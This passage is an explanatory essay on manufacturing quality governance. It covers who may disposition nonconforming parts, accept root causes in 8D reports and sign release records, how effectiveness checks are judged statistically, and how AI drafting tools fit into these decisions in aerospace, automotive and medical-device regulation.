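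Even an approved engineer may rule only on minor nonconformances. The supplier must refer a fault to Boeing if it affects safety, performance or the way the supplier's part fits a Boeing part, or if it is in a critical part. If the undersized bore receives a shaft that Boeing supplies, Boeing probably has to make the decision, however small the error. A supplier that builds to Boeing's drawings must also name a Boeing engineer in every use-as-is or repair decision.

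A supplier's engineers first propose dispositions while Boeing's engineers coach them and make the decisions, and Boeing delegates the authority only once they have shown that they can do the work. A manufacturer could run a similar trial of an AI system by having it propose dispositions and comparing them with those of an engineer who hasn't seen its proposals. The comparison should give more weight to errors with more serious consequences, because a system could agree with the engineer on hundreds of routine reworks and still accept the one housing that would seize in the cold.

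Audits continue after delegation, and the supplier must sample its closed records. The standard sample is 73 records, or fewer if the supplier does not have many. This figure comes from 0.05 × 0.95 × (1.96 / 0.05)², which gives a margin of error of five percentage points at 95% confidence if about 5% of the records have problems. A supplier that owns its design passes if at least 75% of the sampled records have no findings. If the share is below 65%, Boeing may reduce the supplier's authority immediately.

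The pass mark seems low, though a finding may be only a missing entry. The sample is also too small to be precise near that mark. If a quarter of the records have problems, the margin of error from 73 records is about ten percentage points, so a supplier could pass one year and fail the next without any change in its work. Suppliers that build to Boeing's drawings also send it a monthly list of closed records, and its engineers choose some to review.

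If a supplier breaks the rules, Boeing can put it on probation with closer oversight, narrow the scope of its letter, or withdraw the authority. Boeing can withdraw authority without taking the lesser steps first, and can also revoke one person's authority without affecting anyone else's.

### Rules approved in advance

Machinists make the same mistakes repeatedly, and a board that has approved the same fix 50 times gains little from meeting again. It can instead approve a standard repair procedure, which specifies a type of fault, the limits within which it applies, and the work to do. For the housings, a similar procedure for rework might read: "If a single bore measures between 11.980 and 12.000 mm, and the housing has no other fault and no earlier rework, bore it to 12.010 mm and remeasure." The board would still review any housing that doesn't meet these conditions.

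A program could apply this rule to each measurement as it arrives. By approving the rule, the board has in effect decided each case, except where the program lacks a relevant fact. For example, if nobody has recorded a crack beside the bore, the program will send the cracked housing for rework that the board never meant to allow.

Customers already accept part of this arrangement. Under Wang, a supplier that applies an approved standard repair within its limits doesn't need the customer's approval for each part. Repairs outside those limits need the ordinary approvals. Morehead and colleagues require the board and the customer to approve the procedure first, and the approval must set how long or how often the contractor may use it before re-evaluation. The contractor also counts the uses, because without a count a standard repair can become a permanent substitute for replacing a worn tool.

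Under both sets of rules, however, people still apply the procedure. Morehead and colleagues assign the preliminary review to quality personnel appointed by the contractor, and Boeing's records must identify who decided the disposition. Neither document provides for a program taking over this second step. For a rework rule as simple as the one above, this step is mostly comparing a number with two limits, which a program does more reliably than a tired inspector, although the inspector is better at noticing the crack.

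An automatic rule for using parts as they are is harder to defend. If a program accepts every bore down to 11.998 mm, the real minimum is 11.998 mm and the drawing is wrong. The company has widened a tolerance without the analysis a design change would require, including the calculation at −40°C. If the engineers believe 11.998 mm is safe, they should change the drawing. Boeing's *MRB Quality Requirements* (2005) encourage this by holding use-as-is parts until someone has investigated the cause and considered whether changing a drawing, tool or procedure would prevent a recurrence.

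Boeing allows suppliers to rely on precedent, which is the closest its rules come to approving use as is in advance. If Boeing's engineers have accepted a fault before, a supplier's engineer can cite that decision for a new part with the same part number, as long as the fault is in the same location and is identical or less severe. A Boeing engineer must revalidate the precedent at least every 18 months. Several faults close together count as a new case, even if a precedent covers each one, because their combined effect may be worse.

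An AI model could search thousands of old records for precedents in seconds, but it may treat a similar case as an identical one. Morehead and colleagues warn that people introduce errors when they copy and paste repair steps from earlier jobs instead of working from a common source. A language model that drafts dispositions from old records could make the same kind of mistake faster. A fixed check on part number, location and measured size would catch many of these errors before the draft reached an engineer.

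Car makers give a different kind of advance approval. A concession for 500 housings, or for all those made before a certain date, covers parts that nobody has yet measured. Because the customer has already made the decision, software can check each housing against the agreed limits and stop shipments after 500. Software is well suited to stopping shipments because a production manager under pressure to deliver might be tempted to ship more than the approved number.

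ISO 13485 allows a similar division of work when medical devices are reworked, because the company approves the rework procedure before anyone uses it. Whether the standard allows a standing concession is less clear. The record could name the engineer who approved the concession, but the company would have to show that the same justification holds for every pump it covers.

In an American aircraft factory, whether a program may apply an approved rule to nonconforming parts depends on whether the individual who approved the rule has thereby made the "disposition determination" for each part it later covers. FAA guidance on nonconforming articles doesn't address this. It is reasonable to say the individual has done so for scrap and simple rework, where the rule fixes the outcome and an inspector verifies it. The case is much weaker for using a part as is, because someone still has to judge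 whether accepting the fault is a major or a minor design change. A manufacturer can describe the rule in the quality manual it submits to the FAA, identify who approves it and who handles the exceptions, and wait for the agency's answer before turning the program on.

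## Accepting a root cause and closing a corrective action

Rework has brought the three housings to the right size, but the machine that made them has not changed. The supplier sends the pump maker an 8D report that names a worn boring tool as the cause and proposes a limit on the number of bores each tool may cut. A supplier quality engineer at the pump maker has to decide whether the worn tool caused the small bores, whether the limit fits the risk, and, some weeks later, whether the limit has worked. If the form has only one signature box, at the end, the engineer can easily accept a sensible action for a cause nobody has tested.

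### Disciplines four to eight

Ford (2024) described its version of the 8D method to the US road-safety regulator, which was investigating fractured engine intake valves. In the fourth discipline, the team must compare alternative causes before it verifies one. It also looks for the escape point, the place closest to the cause where the company should have caught the defect but didn't. In the fifth, the team verifies in advance that the chosen action will work without undesirable effects. In the sixth, it improves the check at the escape point and monitors long-term results. The team applies the lesson to similar processes in the seventh and closes the report in the eighth.

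ARP9136, the aerospace counterpart, numbers its nine steps from 0 to 8 and follows nearly the same order. Under either method, the company accepts the cause at step 4, the action at step 5 and the result at step 6. A typical division of the work looks like this:

| Decision | Inside the company | Outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| The stated cause is the real one | The team proposes it; a quality or engineering manager accepts it | The customer, for an 8D report; the certification body, for an audit finding |
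| The action fits the risk | The manager of the process, with quality; senior management if the change is expensive | The customer, if the action changes a process it has approved; the FAA, for a major design change |
| The action worked | Quality staff, preferably from outside the team | The customer or certification body that raised the problem |

Regulators generally come in after these decisions and judge the quality system as a whole. Under the inspection program that FDA has used since February, investigators evaluate whether a device maker's quality system gives reasonable assurance of safe and effective devices, and whether the company uses risk management effectively. They can still read individual files. According to FDA, the QMSR ended an exemption that had kept supplier audit reports from investigators, so an investigator could now compare an audit report that mentions the missing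 tool limit with an 8D report that lists operator error as the cause.

### Rules that require a procedure but name no approver

None of the main rules names the person who accepts a root cause or closes a corrective action. They differ mainly in what the procedure must cover. Section 21.137(i) of the aviation rules applies to departures from the approved quality system as well as to defective parts. FAA guidance lists the steps, from identifying the cause to reviewing the action taken. If a supplier is responsible, the manufacturer should pass the requirement down to that supplier. The guidance also recommends that senior management study the data on nonconforming material and determine appropriate levels of corrective action. Senior managers therefore have a role in deciding how much the company does, but the guidance doesn't make them responsible for accepting each root cause.

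Clause 8.5.2 of ISO 13485 requires a device maker to take corrective action without undue delay and in proportion to the effects of the nonconformity. The maker's procedure must cover finding the cause, deciding whether to act, checking that the action does not harm the device, and reviewing whether it worked. Clause 8.5.3 sets similar requirements for potential nonconformities. For example, a machine may not have made a bad part yet but use the same tool as one that has.

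The ISO text requires only a "review" of effectiveness, but FDA says in the QMSR preamble that manufacturers must verify or validate corrective and preventive actions to ensure that they are effective and don't adversely affect the finished device. It also recommends quantitative evidence where the risk justifies it. It is not enough for a reviewer to confirm that the supplier has programmed the tool limit into its machine, because that shows only that the action exists.

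The same three decisions appear in FDA slides for auditors in the Medical Device Single Audit Program, where one audit serves several countries' regulators. The auditors check that investigations identify underlying causes "where possible", that action is in proportion to the risk, and that the company reviews whether the action worked. "Where possible" is a useful qualification because some investigations don't find a cause. A company that records "cause not found" and tightens its inspection is more honest than one that invents a cause to close the file.

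For car parts, clause 10.2.3 of IATF 16949 requires a documented problem-solving process that includes root-cause analysis, systemic corrective action and verification that the action worked. If the customer prescribes a method, the supplier must use it. According to IATF, Ford's requirements in force since June 15, 2026 add one such method, the "3×5 Why", to the rules on nonconformities and corrective actions.

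In its usual form, the method asks "why?" up to five times about each of three things: why the defect occurred, why nobody detected it, and why the management system allowed it. For the housings, three rounds might be enough:

| Why did the bores come out small? | Why did inspection pass them? | Why did the system allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's cutting edge was worn | The supplier measured only the first five bores after each tool change | The supplier's risk analysis did not include tool wear |
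| The tool had cut 1,600 bores | The inspection plan assumed that the size would stay constant | The analysis relied on a capability study of 125 bores, all cut with a new tool |
| No rule limited its use | The people who wrote the plan had seen data only from new tools | Nobody had to revisit the analysis when orders grew |

The last two columns are the reason to use the method, since a supplier under pressure tends to stop at the first. But the entries in a completed table are only claims until records confirm them, such as the tool log for the 1,600 bores and the inspection records for the first five. Without such evidence, each "because" is a guess that makes the next one seem better supported than it is.

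### Testing a proposed cause

A good explanation of a defect accounts for where it appears and where it doesn't. It should also let the team switch the defect on and off and explain why inspection missed it.

Suppose the supplier's first draft had blamed an operator for entering the wrong tool setting during lot 7, and had proposed retraining the operator. The pump maker then measures housings from several lots. Lots 5 to 8 were all cut with the same tool, and their average bore fell from 12.0060 mm in lot 5 to 12.0040, 12.0023 and 12.0010 mm in the next three. Lot 9, cut with a new tool, averaged 12.0060 mm again. The tools used before lot 5 had each cut only two lots.

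| Test | Worn tool | Operator error |
|---|---|---|
| Where the defect appears and where it doesn't | Bores shrink from lot 5 to lot 8 and recover with a new tool | A wrong setting would change the size in one step; here it drifts across several shifts and operators |
| Switching it on and off | The old tool makes small bores again, and a new one stops them | A retrained operator using the old tool still makes small bores |
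| Why inspection missed it | The supplier measured bores only when the tool was new | A wrong setting at a tool change would have shown up in the first five bores |

The on-off test is quick if the supplier still has the old tool. A machinist cuts five bores in scrap metal with a new tool and five with the old one, then repeats both runs in case the machine warmed up between them. The new tool cuts at about 12.009 mm and the old one at about 12.001 mm, a difference of more than five standard deviations, so five bores with each are enough to show it. Counting rejects would be much slower, because at a defect rate of 6% the machinist would need 49 bores for a 95% chance of seeing at least one undersized bore. If the old tool has been thrown away, the supplier can wear out another, but that takes 1,600 bores.

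Ford's valve fractures are a more difficult case. According to Ford, valves that had fractured in customers' vehicles had rehardened metal on the surface at the third keeper groove, near the end of the valve stem. The rehardened metal was white martensite, a hard and brittle form of steel. The supplier's file on the problem is called "Grinder Burn", meaning overheating during grinding. Another 8D report examined valves whose tips were harder than the specification allowed.

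Finding brittle metal at the groove is strong evidence, but it covers only half of the first test. The team must also examine valves that didn't break. If most of them have the same burn, something else must determine which valves fail. For the on-off test, the supplier could deliberately grind some valves too hot and run them on a test rig beside good ones. This takes longer than swapping a boring tool, so it is more tempting to skip.

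Accepting a cause can also call the containment boundary into question. If wear explains the small bores, lots 2, 4 and 10 are suspect too, because each was the second lot cut by its tool. With an average bore of 12.0040 mm and a standard deviation of 0.0015 mm, about 0.4% of their bores would be undersized, or one or two housings per lot. A sample of 50 from lot 4 would probably have missed them. Whoever accepts the cause should therefore tell whoever accepted the containment, and ask whether the boundary is still right.

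### When the operator did make a mistake

"Operator error" sometimes accurately describes what happened. If the work instruction said to change the tool after 800 bores and the operator carried on, the operator did make a mistake. Even then, the investigation should continue. Perhaps the storeroom had no new tools, or the operator had no way to see the count. Other operators may have been skipping the change for months.

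FDA expects a quality system to identify and correct improper training, failures to follow procedures, and inadequate procedures, which need different remedies. In the example, no procedure limited the tool's use, so the operator broke no rule, and retraining would have taught nothing except perhaps to be more careful. Retraining is popular partly because a supplier can complete it in an afternoon and prove it with an attendance sheet. An engineer who receives an 8D report with retraining as its only action should ask what would stop a tired, well-trained person from doing the same thing again.

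### Whether to act, and how much

Not every nonconformity needs a full 8D. FDA says the depth of an investigation should match the significance and risk of the problem, and that a simple investigation followed by trend analysis is sometimes acceptable. If a molding process's reject rate rises from its normal 5% to 10%, for example, FDA says an investigation is needed.

A computer can detect such a rise, but somebody has to decide how much data it needs before it opens an investigation. If the reject rate stays at 5%, a batch of 20 parts will contain two or more rejects about 26% of the time, so a program that opens an investigation whenever a batch reaches 10% would open many unnecessary ones. With batches of 100, ten or more rejects would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. Waiting for 100 parts therefore reduces false alarms, but it also delays the detection of a real increase. The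 company might accept more false alarms for an infusion pump than for a carton.

Once the company has decided to act on the housings, it can compare the options. The estimates below assume normally distributed bores with the same standard deviation as before.

| Action | Average bore in the worst lot | Undersized bores |
|---|---:|---:|
| Retrain the operator, with up to 1,600 bores per tool | 12.0010 mm | about 8% |
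| Limit each tool to 800 bores | 12.0040 mm | about 0.2% |
| Limit each tool to 400 bores | 12.0060 mm | about 0.003% |
| Limit each tool to 800 bores and set new tools to cut 0.003 mm larger | 12.0070 mm | under 0.001% |

The smallest percentages depend on the far tail of the bell curve, where results from real machines often differ from the curve, so they are better for ranking the options than for predicting defects. Even so, an 800-bore limit alone looks too weak for a fuel pump or an infusion pump, because it would leave about eight undersized housings in every 4,000. A 400-bore limit would fix this but use twice as many tools. The last option costs almost nothing extra, because the tolerance has plenty of room at the upper end.

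Choosing a row from this table involves factors the table leaves out, although software could have produced the table and an optimizer might have found the last row faster than a person. Each tool change is a chance to enter a wrong setting, so halving the tool's life doubles those chances. A larger initial setting could also expose a different fault, such as a bore that is no longer round. This is why Ford requires verification in the fifth discipline, before the change goes into production, as well as validation afterwards. In the car industry, the customer may also have to approve the new setting as a process change, in which case the supplier cannot simply adopt it on the day the report is due.

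### How many good parts show that the action worked

Suppose the supplier makes the change, measures 30 housings, finds no undersized bores and asks the pump maker to close the report. If the true defect rate is *p*, the chance of finding no defects in *n* randomly chosen parts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest defect rate still reasonably consistent with the result, which is close to 3/*n* when the rate is small.

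Thirty good parts therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the defect rate is below roughly 10%. Lot 7's defect rate was about 6% before any change, so even with no improvement, the supplier would have had about a one-in-six chance of finding 30 good housings in a row.

| Good parts, with no defects found | 95% upper limit on the defect rate |
|---:|---:|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
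| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

The number of housings needed depends on what the engineer wants to know. Fifty good housings show that the defect rate has fallen below 6%, since an unchanged process would produce that result less than 5% of the time. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 good housings, or seven and a half lots. If one of the 3,000 is undersized, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 0.16%, and the supplier needs roughly 4,700 parts with only that one defect to bring it back to 0.1%. If the inspection finds only 80% of undersized bores, the requirement rises from 3,000 good housings to 3,750.

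The formula also assumes that the parts could have shown the defect. Three thousand good bores cut by new tools would give no evidence about wear. The supplier should include the last bores each tool cuts before it is replaced, because those are most likely to be small.

Measuring the bores can greatly reduce the number of parts that need to be checked. If the last 50 bores before a tool change average at least 3.8 standard deviations above the minimum size, the measurements support a defect rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. With the 800-bore limit and the larger setting, the last 50 should average about 12.006 mm, which is four standard deviations above the minimum. This method works only if the sizes follow a bell curve, and it won't reveal an occasional chipped tool. It would be sensible to close the report provisionally based on the 50 measurements and keep counting defects over the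 next several lots.

A company can perform an effectiveness check and still get it wrong, as two FDA warning letters described by MedDeviceGuide show. One went to Beta Bionics, an insulin pump maker, in January 2026. The company had tested a corrective action on its own employees instead of on the people who use the device. It had also diluted its complaint rate by dividing by an inflated number of opportunities. As a hypothetical example, 30 complaints about 1,000 pumps is a rate of 3%. If the company counts each of 90 days' use as a separate opportunity, the rate falls to about 0.03%, too low to trigger a threshold set with the 3% figure in mind.

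At Medline, a maker of medical supplies, complaints exceeded the company's own threshold for three consecutive quarters. Its procedure required staff to return the record to an earlier phase when an effectiveness check failed, but nobody did. Reopening a record by mistake, like placing a hold by mistake, does little harm, so a program could reopen the record as soon as a rate exceeds its threshold. A person still needs to choose the threshold and the denominator before the results arrive, when there is less reason to choose convenient ones.

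### Deadlines from certification bodies

A certification body becomes involved if its auditor raises a nonconformity, for example because the supplier keeps closing 8D reports with untested causes. The current rules for IATF 16949 audits, the sixth edition, took effect on January 1, 2025. TÜV NORD's *Description of the Certification Procedure IATF 16949:2016* (2025) sets out the evidence a company must submit after a major nonconformity, counting from the audit's closing meeting:

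- Within 15 days, it must show its containment and correction, the root-cause analysis with the method used, and a plan for systemic corrective action. The analysis must consider whether the cause affects other processes and products, and the plan must say how the company will verify effectiveness.
- Within 60 days, it must show that it has carried out the plan and verified that the action worked.

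For a minor nonconformity, all the evidence is due within 60 days. The certification body must respond to the 15-day evidence, and resolve any rejection, within 30 days of the closing meeting, according to NSF's *IATF Rule 6th Edition*. Missing the deadlines leads to withdrawal of the certificate. DQS, another certification body, also lists a requirement that an auditor raise a major nonconformity if the company has not acted effectively and in time on performance problems that a car maker has reported.

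These deadlines ensure that a company acts, but they can arrive before it has enough parts to show statistically that the action worked. Say the housing supplier ships one lot a week and has its new tool limit running by day 20. By day 60 it will have shipped five more lots, or 2,000 housings. Even if all are good, they show only that the defect rate is below 0.15%. A company with lower volumes might have only 50 parts by then. It can meet the deadline by verifying the action another way, such as with measurements from worn tools, but it should not present two months without complaints as proof.

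The certification body cannot make up for weak evidence by investigating the cause itself. NSF gives the minimum extra audit time for verification as 30 minutes for each minor nonconformity and one to three hours for each major one. That is enough time to read the file, question the team and look at the machine, but not to repeat the on-off test. The auditor's acceptance therefore means that the analysis looks sound and the action is in place. Only the supplier and its customer can establish whether the cause is true.

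Anyone working to these dates should check for later changes in VDA QMC's *SIs for the IATF Rules*. This page from the German car industry's quality center lists official interpretations that alter the rules, the latest in force since July 2026.

### Language models and true causes

A language model can search a company's old 8D reports, suggest causes the team hasn't considered and draft the "why" table. It could also flag a report that has no evidence for why inspection missed the defect. But there is little good published evidence on how often such models find the true cause of a manufacturing fault. Anyone shown an accuracy figure should first ask what counted as a correct answer.

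The easiest way for a factory to test a model is to compare its answers with the causes in closed reports, but this measures agreement with the people who wrote them. Suppose investigators found the true cause in 60 of 100 old reports and stopped at something like operator error in the other 40. A model that found the true cause every time would agree with only 60 reports. A model that had learned the company's habits might agree with 90 and so score higher, even though it would be right in only 50 to 70 cases.

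Old files also contain outdated ideas. Before its 8D work on the fractured valves, Ford used a shorter process called a 6-Panel. It told the regulator that the 6-Panel document dated from early in the work, was not specific to the cause of the alleged defect, and did not appear to have been updated since 2021. A person who had worked on the valves would know to treat it with caution. A model retrieving documents by subject might give an early hypothesis the same weight as a later finding unless the files record that the finding superseded it.

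A better test would use faults that somebody created deliberately, so that the causes are known. A supplier could fit a worn tool, enter a wrong setting or loosen a clamp on a machine making parts that will be scrapped, then give the measurements and logs to the model and, separately, to experienced engineers. Closed cases would also be suitable if the original team had switched the defect on and off, but the testers would have to remove everything written after the investigation began, since a later email or drawing change could reveal the cause.

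The results should include the engineers' score and the score from always guessing the most common cause. If worn tools cause 40% of the faults, a model with 40% accuracy does no better than that guess. The results should also show how often the model named a cause when the evidence could not support one. Such tests need a fair number of faults. If a model gets 16 out of 20 right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 56% to 94%, which is too wide to tell whether it is better than the engineers.

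A manufacturer can use a model's suggestions without knowing its accuracy if it physically tests each suggested cause. If a model suggests a worn tool, boring ten holes in scrap metal will support or refute the idea. The risk is greater when a cause is expensive to test, because the engineer then has to judge the explanation largely by how well it reads.

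## Who may sign, and what signers answer for

When a supplier quality engineer accepts the worn tool as the cause of the small bores, that engineer's name goes on the 8D report. Someone should have decided beforehand that the engineer was fit to make that judgment. Most rules that reserve a decision for authorized people let the company choose them, and few explain how to choose. The fullest American explanation concerns a different signature, the one that releases a finished aircraft part.

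### How a company authorizes a signer

An American manufacturer with an FAA production approval can certify its own engines, propellers and parts on FAA Form 8130-3. Section 21.137(o) of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the company to have procedures for selecting, appointing, training, managing and removing the people who sign the form, and FAA guidance explains how to carry out each step.

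Candidates should know the regulations and have technical experience suited to the part's complexity. Their qualifications should match those of the FAA's designees, people outside the agency whom it authorizes to do the same work. The company's file on each signer should include references for both character and technical ability.

A current list names each signer and gives the functions, scope and location their appointment is limited to, so an engineer authorized to release fuel pumps at one plant can't release propeller blades at another. Training covers the form and the requirements of importing countries, and part of it recurs every 36 months. The company monitors the signers, audits the whole program, and has a process for narrowing or withdrawing an authorization. It should also work out how many signers its workload needs, which is easy to neglect because the paperwork looks the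 same whether or not signers have time to look.

When the FAA created this option in 2015, two commenters objected that it would remove an independent check, because designees sometimes rejected parts. The FAA replied that designees issued the vast majority of these forms and already worked for the manufacturers, and that the companies' own signers would need equivalent training. That is a fair answer about who pays the signer, but a designee also answers to the FAA, which may make it easier to refuse an employer.

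No regulation requires the same care in choosing the engineer who accepts root causes. A company could follow the same five steps but would need a different test of competence. Knowing how to complete an 8D form won't help anyone notice that a wrong setting can't explain a bore that shrinks gradually over four lots. A better test would be to give candidates old reports, some with causes the company later disproved, and check which ones they reject.

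### Named people and interchangeable ones

Some rules require companies to name a particular person to the regulator. American production approval holders must identify an accountable manager, who is responsible for all production operations and has authority over them. Garmin and Williams International asked for a simple point of contact instead, and other commenters proposed the quality manager. The FAA rejected both ideas because it wanted someone who could speak for the company and whose authority extended beyond the quality system. The manager may delegate functions, and the FAA wrote that it did not intend the rule to make the manager personally liable for production.

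EASA's *21.A.131 Scope*, which gives the European rules for production organizations and the agency's guidance, describes a similar accountable manager, who can be the chief executive or someone the chief executive nominates. The accountable manager nominates people to ensure compliance, and they must have direct access to the accountable manager. The aviation authority must approve any replacement of these people. The quality manager should be independent of the production functions, although a small company may, if the authority agrees, give up that independence and assign the job to the accountable manager.

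There are more European certifying staff, who sign the release certificates, and they are easier to replace. They need suitable knowledge, background and experience, and a document showing what they may sign. EASA also recommends a feedback system to check that they still meet the company's standards.

Article 15 of the EU Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, requires a manufacturer to have at least one person responsible for regulatory compliance. That person needs either a relevant degree and a year of experience in device regulation or quality systems, or four years of such experience. The duties include ensuring that the company checks devices properly before release and reports serious incidents. Small companies may use an outside expert who is permanently available to them. If several people share the job, the company must put the division of duties in writing.

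IATF 16949 requires car-parts makers to define responsibilities for product safety but doesn't create a comparable post. Some customers do, including Volkswagen, whose suppliers must appoint a product safety and conformity representative. The representative looks for safety and legal problems in the product and reports them to management.

| Decision or duty | Who the rule requires |
|---|---|
| Overall production, US and EU aviation | A named accountable manager, known to the authority |
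| Regulatory compliance, EU medical devices | One or more named people, registered with the authorities |
| Product safety, cars | A named representative, if the customer requires one |
| Release of an aircraft part, US and EU | Anyone the company has authorized for that kind of part |
| Disposition, US aviation | Any authorized individual |
| Concession, medical devices | Anyone with authority under the company's procedure, whose identity goes in the record |
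| Acceptance of a root cause | Nobody in particular, unless a procedure or contract adds a name or role |

The people whose names regulators know seldom decide what happens to a particular part. For example, the person responsible for an infusion pump's regulatory compliance must ensure that release checks happen but needn't perform them. The people who do decide are mostly interchangeable, so if one engineer is on vacation, another with the same scope can sign. Companies sometimes confuse these roles and route every approval to one senior manager, who then has hundreds of records to sign and knows little about any of them.

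### Signing on the regulator's behalf

Manufacturers also employ people who sign for the government. Under Part 183 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the FAA can designate an individual as its representative, or a whole organization through an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Boeing pays the members of its ODA unit, but they represent the FAA. By contrast, a company signs the release documents described above in its own name.

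The unit's tasks include issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a finished airplane is safe to operate. The FAA took that task back for the 737 MAX in 2019, after two crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production problems. It returned part of the authority on September 29, 2025, under a plan for Boeing and the agency to issue certificates for some of these airplanes on alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). Since July 20, 2026, Boeing has been able to issue them for all 737 MAX and 787 airplanes, according to FAA (2026), although the agency continues its own inspections and audits.

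The alternating weeks were a rough experiment. If Boeing's signers had been more lenient than the FAA's, the agency's findings might have differed between the two sets of weeks, but over eight months they were comparable. The announcement doesn't give the counts, though, and presumably everyone knew whose week it was, so the comparison is weaker evidence of how a Boeing signer would act when a delivery was overdue and nobody was comparing results.

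In 2020 the FAA alleged that Boeing managers had pressed workers to inspect an aircraft that was not ready, and had threatened to replace them. According to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers* (2020), the agency also alleged that a unit manager who reported undue pressure was then refused an interview for a promotion. Retaliation of that kind would not appear in any record of who had lost signing authority.

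In December 2020, Congress responded to the MAX crashes with a law that bars supervisors at makers of transport-category airplanes (broadly, airliners and other large aircraft) from interfering with an ODA unit member's work. Under the text reproduced by FindLaw, a supervisor who interferes can be fined individually. Interference includes harassment, threats and giving the member other duties that conflict with the job. Members must report interference, and the company must investigate and pass the reports to the FAA.

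Pressure on ODA members continued. In September 2025, two weeks before announcing the partial return of Boeing's authority, the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. FAA (2025) found that an employee outside the ODA unit had pressed a member to sign off on a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule, although the member had determined that the airplane did not comply.

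The 2020 law covers a small group, which doesn't include an engineer at the company that makes the fuel pump or a signer who issues a manufacturer's own release documents. Once the FAA approves a company's procedures for those documents, it stops authorizing designees to issue them there, so any protection for the company's signers has to come from its own rules.

### When individuals face fines or prison

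American device and drug law can punish executives for violations they neither committed nor knew about. In the leading case, *United States v. Park* (1975), FDA inspectors found signs of rodents in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees. The agency wrote to the company's president, John Park, and found more signs when it returned. Park argued that dependable subordinates were dealing with the problem. But he knew of similar problems at a warehouse in Philadelphia, so he had reason to doubt that the arrangement worked.

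The Supreme Court upheld his conviction, which carried a $250 fine. Under what lawyers now call the responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors must show that the defendant's position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation, and that the defendant failed to do so. They don't have to prove intent. A defendant can argue that he or she was powerless to prevent the violation.

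The same statute covers infusion pumps, and a first offense can bring up to a year in prison. Any breach of the QMSR makes a device adulterated, so an executive could in theory be guilty over a corrective-action system that had hurt nobody. The known prosecutions involve much more serious conduct. In 2011, four executives of Synthes, an orthopedic device maker, went to prison for five to nine months. The company had promoted a bone cement for a spinal use that the FDA had not cleared, and three patients had died during surgery.

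Under the doctrine, liability depends on a person's authority rather than on whether they signed. An engineer who closes an 8D report in good faith is unlikely to be a defendant, but a vice president who cut the inspection staff in half is more likely to be one, even if they signed no records.

Aviation law is harder on signers. Section 21.2 of the FAA rules prohibits fraudulent, intentionally false or misleading statements in records used to show compliance. A separate criminal statute on fraud in aircraft parts carries up to 15 years in prison if the offense concerns the quality of an installed part, and up to life if the part's failure kills someone. The statute applies only to people who act knowingly and intend to defraud, so an inspector deceived by a forged certificate is not guilty under it. An inspector who signs "I have measured this bore" without measuring it makes a false statement,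 even if the bore is the right size. The wording beside a signature box therefore matters. If it reads "I have reviewed the attached evidence", someone who approves 50 AI-drafted reports without opening them makes an untrue statement each time.

US automotive law focuses on what companies tell the government. Anyone who deliberately misleads the US road safety agency about a defect that has caused death or serious injury can be imprisoned for up to 15 years. The statute exempts a person who did not know that the false report would lead to an accident and who corrects it within a reasonable time. Automotive law has no counterpart to the Park doctrine, so an executive at the coolant-pump maker faces less risk of prosecution than one at the infusion-pump maker over the same three housings. Other countries rely on general criminal law. In 1990, Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the convictions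 of managing directors who had not recalled a leather spray after users reported falling ill.

### The case for personal liability, and the crumple zone

The argument for holding individuals liable is that it gives the person making the decision a share of the risk. Without a penalty, a production manager who ships a doubtful pump meets the month's target while only the patient is at risk. Liability also helps signers resist pressure, because the possibility of prison is harder to argue with than a request for another day. The Court in *Park* considered its standard demanding but "no more stringent than the public has a right to expect" of people who choose such positions.

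There is little direct evidence on whether liability improves decisions on the factory floor, and it can make them worse. Signers who fear punishment may reject good parts, pass every decision upward, or keep quiet about a mistake they discover later. In containment, keeping quiet would be by far the most dangerous of the three.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, raises a different objection in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in a complex automated system can absorb the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it, even though that person had limited control over what happened. One of her examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. A control-room light went out when the system signaled a relief valve to close, so operators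 thought the valve had closed when it was actually stuck open. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators.

In a more recent case, a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, and that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about the inattention that automation encourages. Prosecutors did not charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Although the driver was at fault, the blame was divided unevenly between the driver and Uber.

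Elish's objection applies much more strongly to the way companies use signatures internally than to the Park doctrine. The objection and the doctrine both depend on whether the person had the power to prevent the harm, and a chief executive usually has more of that power than anyone. But suppose an AI agent drafts 8D assessments and the pump maker reduces its reviewers from four to one. When a bad root cause gets through, the file records one engineer's approval but not who decided that one engineer was enough, even though that decision had the most control over the outcome.

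### Evidence, time and the power to refuse

It is fair to hold signers responsible only if they could have reached a different decision and had it upheld. The engineer judging the worn tool therefore first needs the tool log, the bore measurements and the results of swapping the tools, rather than a summary of them. If an AI model wrote the summary, the engineer should be able to trace each claim to the record behind it. In the Purolea letter, the FDA demands that an authorized human clear AI output, but this gives little protection if that person sees only the output.

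Companies seldom calculate how much time reviewers have for each report, though the calculation is simple. If a proper review takes 35 minutes, an engineer with seven working hours can do 12 a day. If drafting software raises the number of reports to 40 a day, each gets about ten minutes. The company can then add reviewers, let the queue grow, or send only the riskier reports for full review. If it does none of these, the person who set the workload should share responsibility for the errors reviewers miss. EASA recommends enough staff to give airworthiness proper consideration "without any undue pressure", which is a sensible test for any of these decisions.

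Manufacturers need to protect a signer's power to refuse before anyone uses it. Article 15 of the European medical device regulation forbids a manufacturer from putting the person responsible for compliance at a disadvantage for doing the job properly. AS9100D requires a management representative with unrestricted access to top management on quality matters. Ordinary signers need similar protection, such as having a manager outside production decide their pay and promotion.

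A refusal should also stay attached to the record. Otherwise a production manager can take the same housing to a second authorized engineer, who may approve it without knowing that the first refused. If a senior manager is allowed to overrule the refusal, that manager should have to sign the decision and give reasons. If the company turns down an engineer's request, such as one for 50 more measurements, the engineer should be able to record that on the report, with the name of whoever refused.

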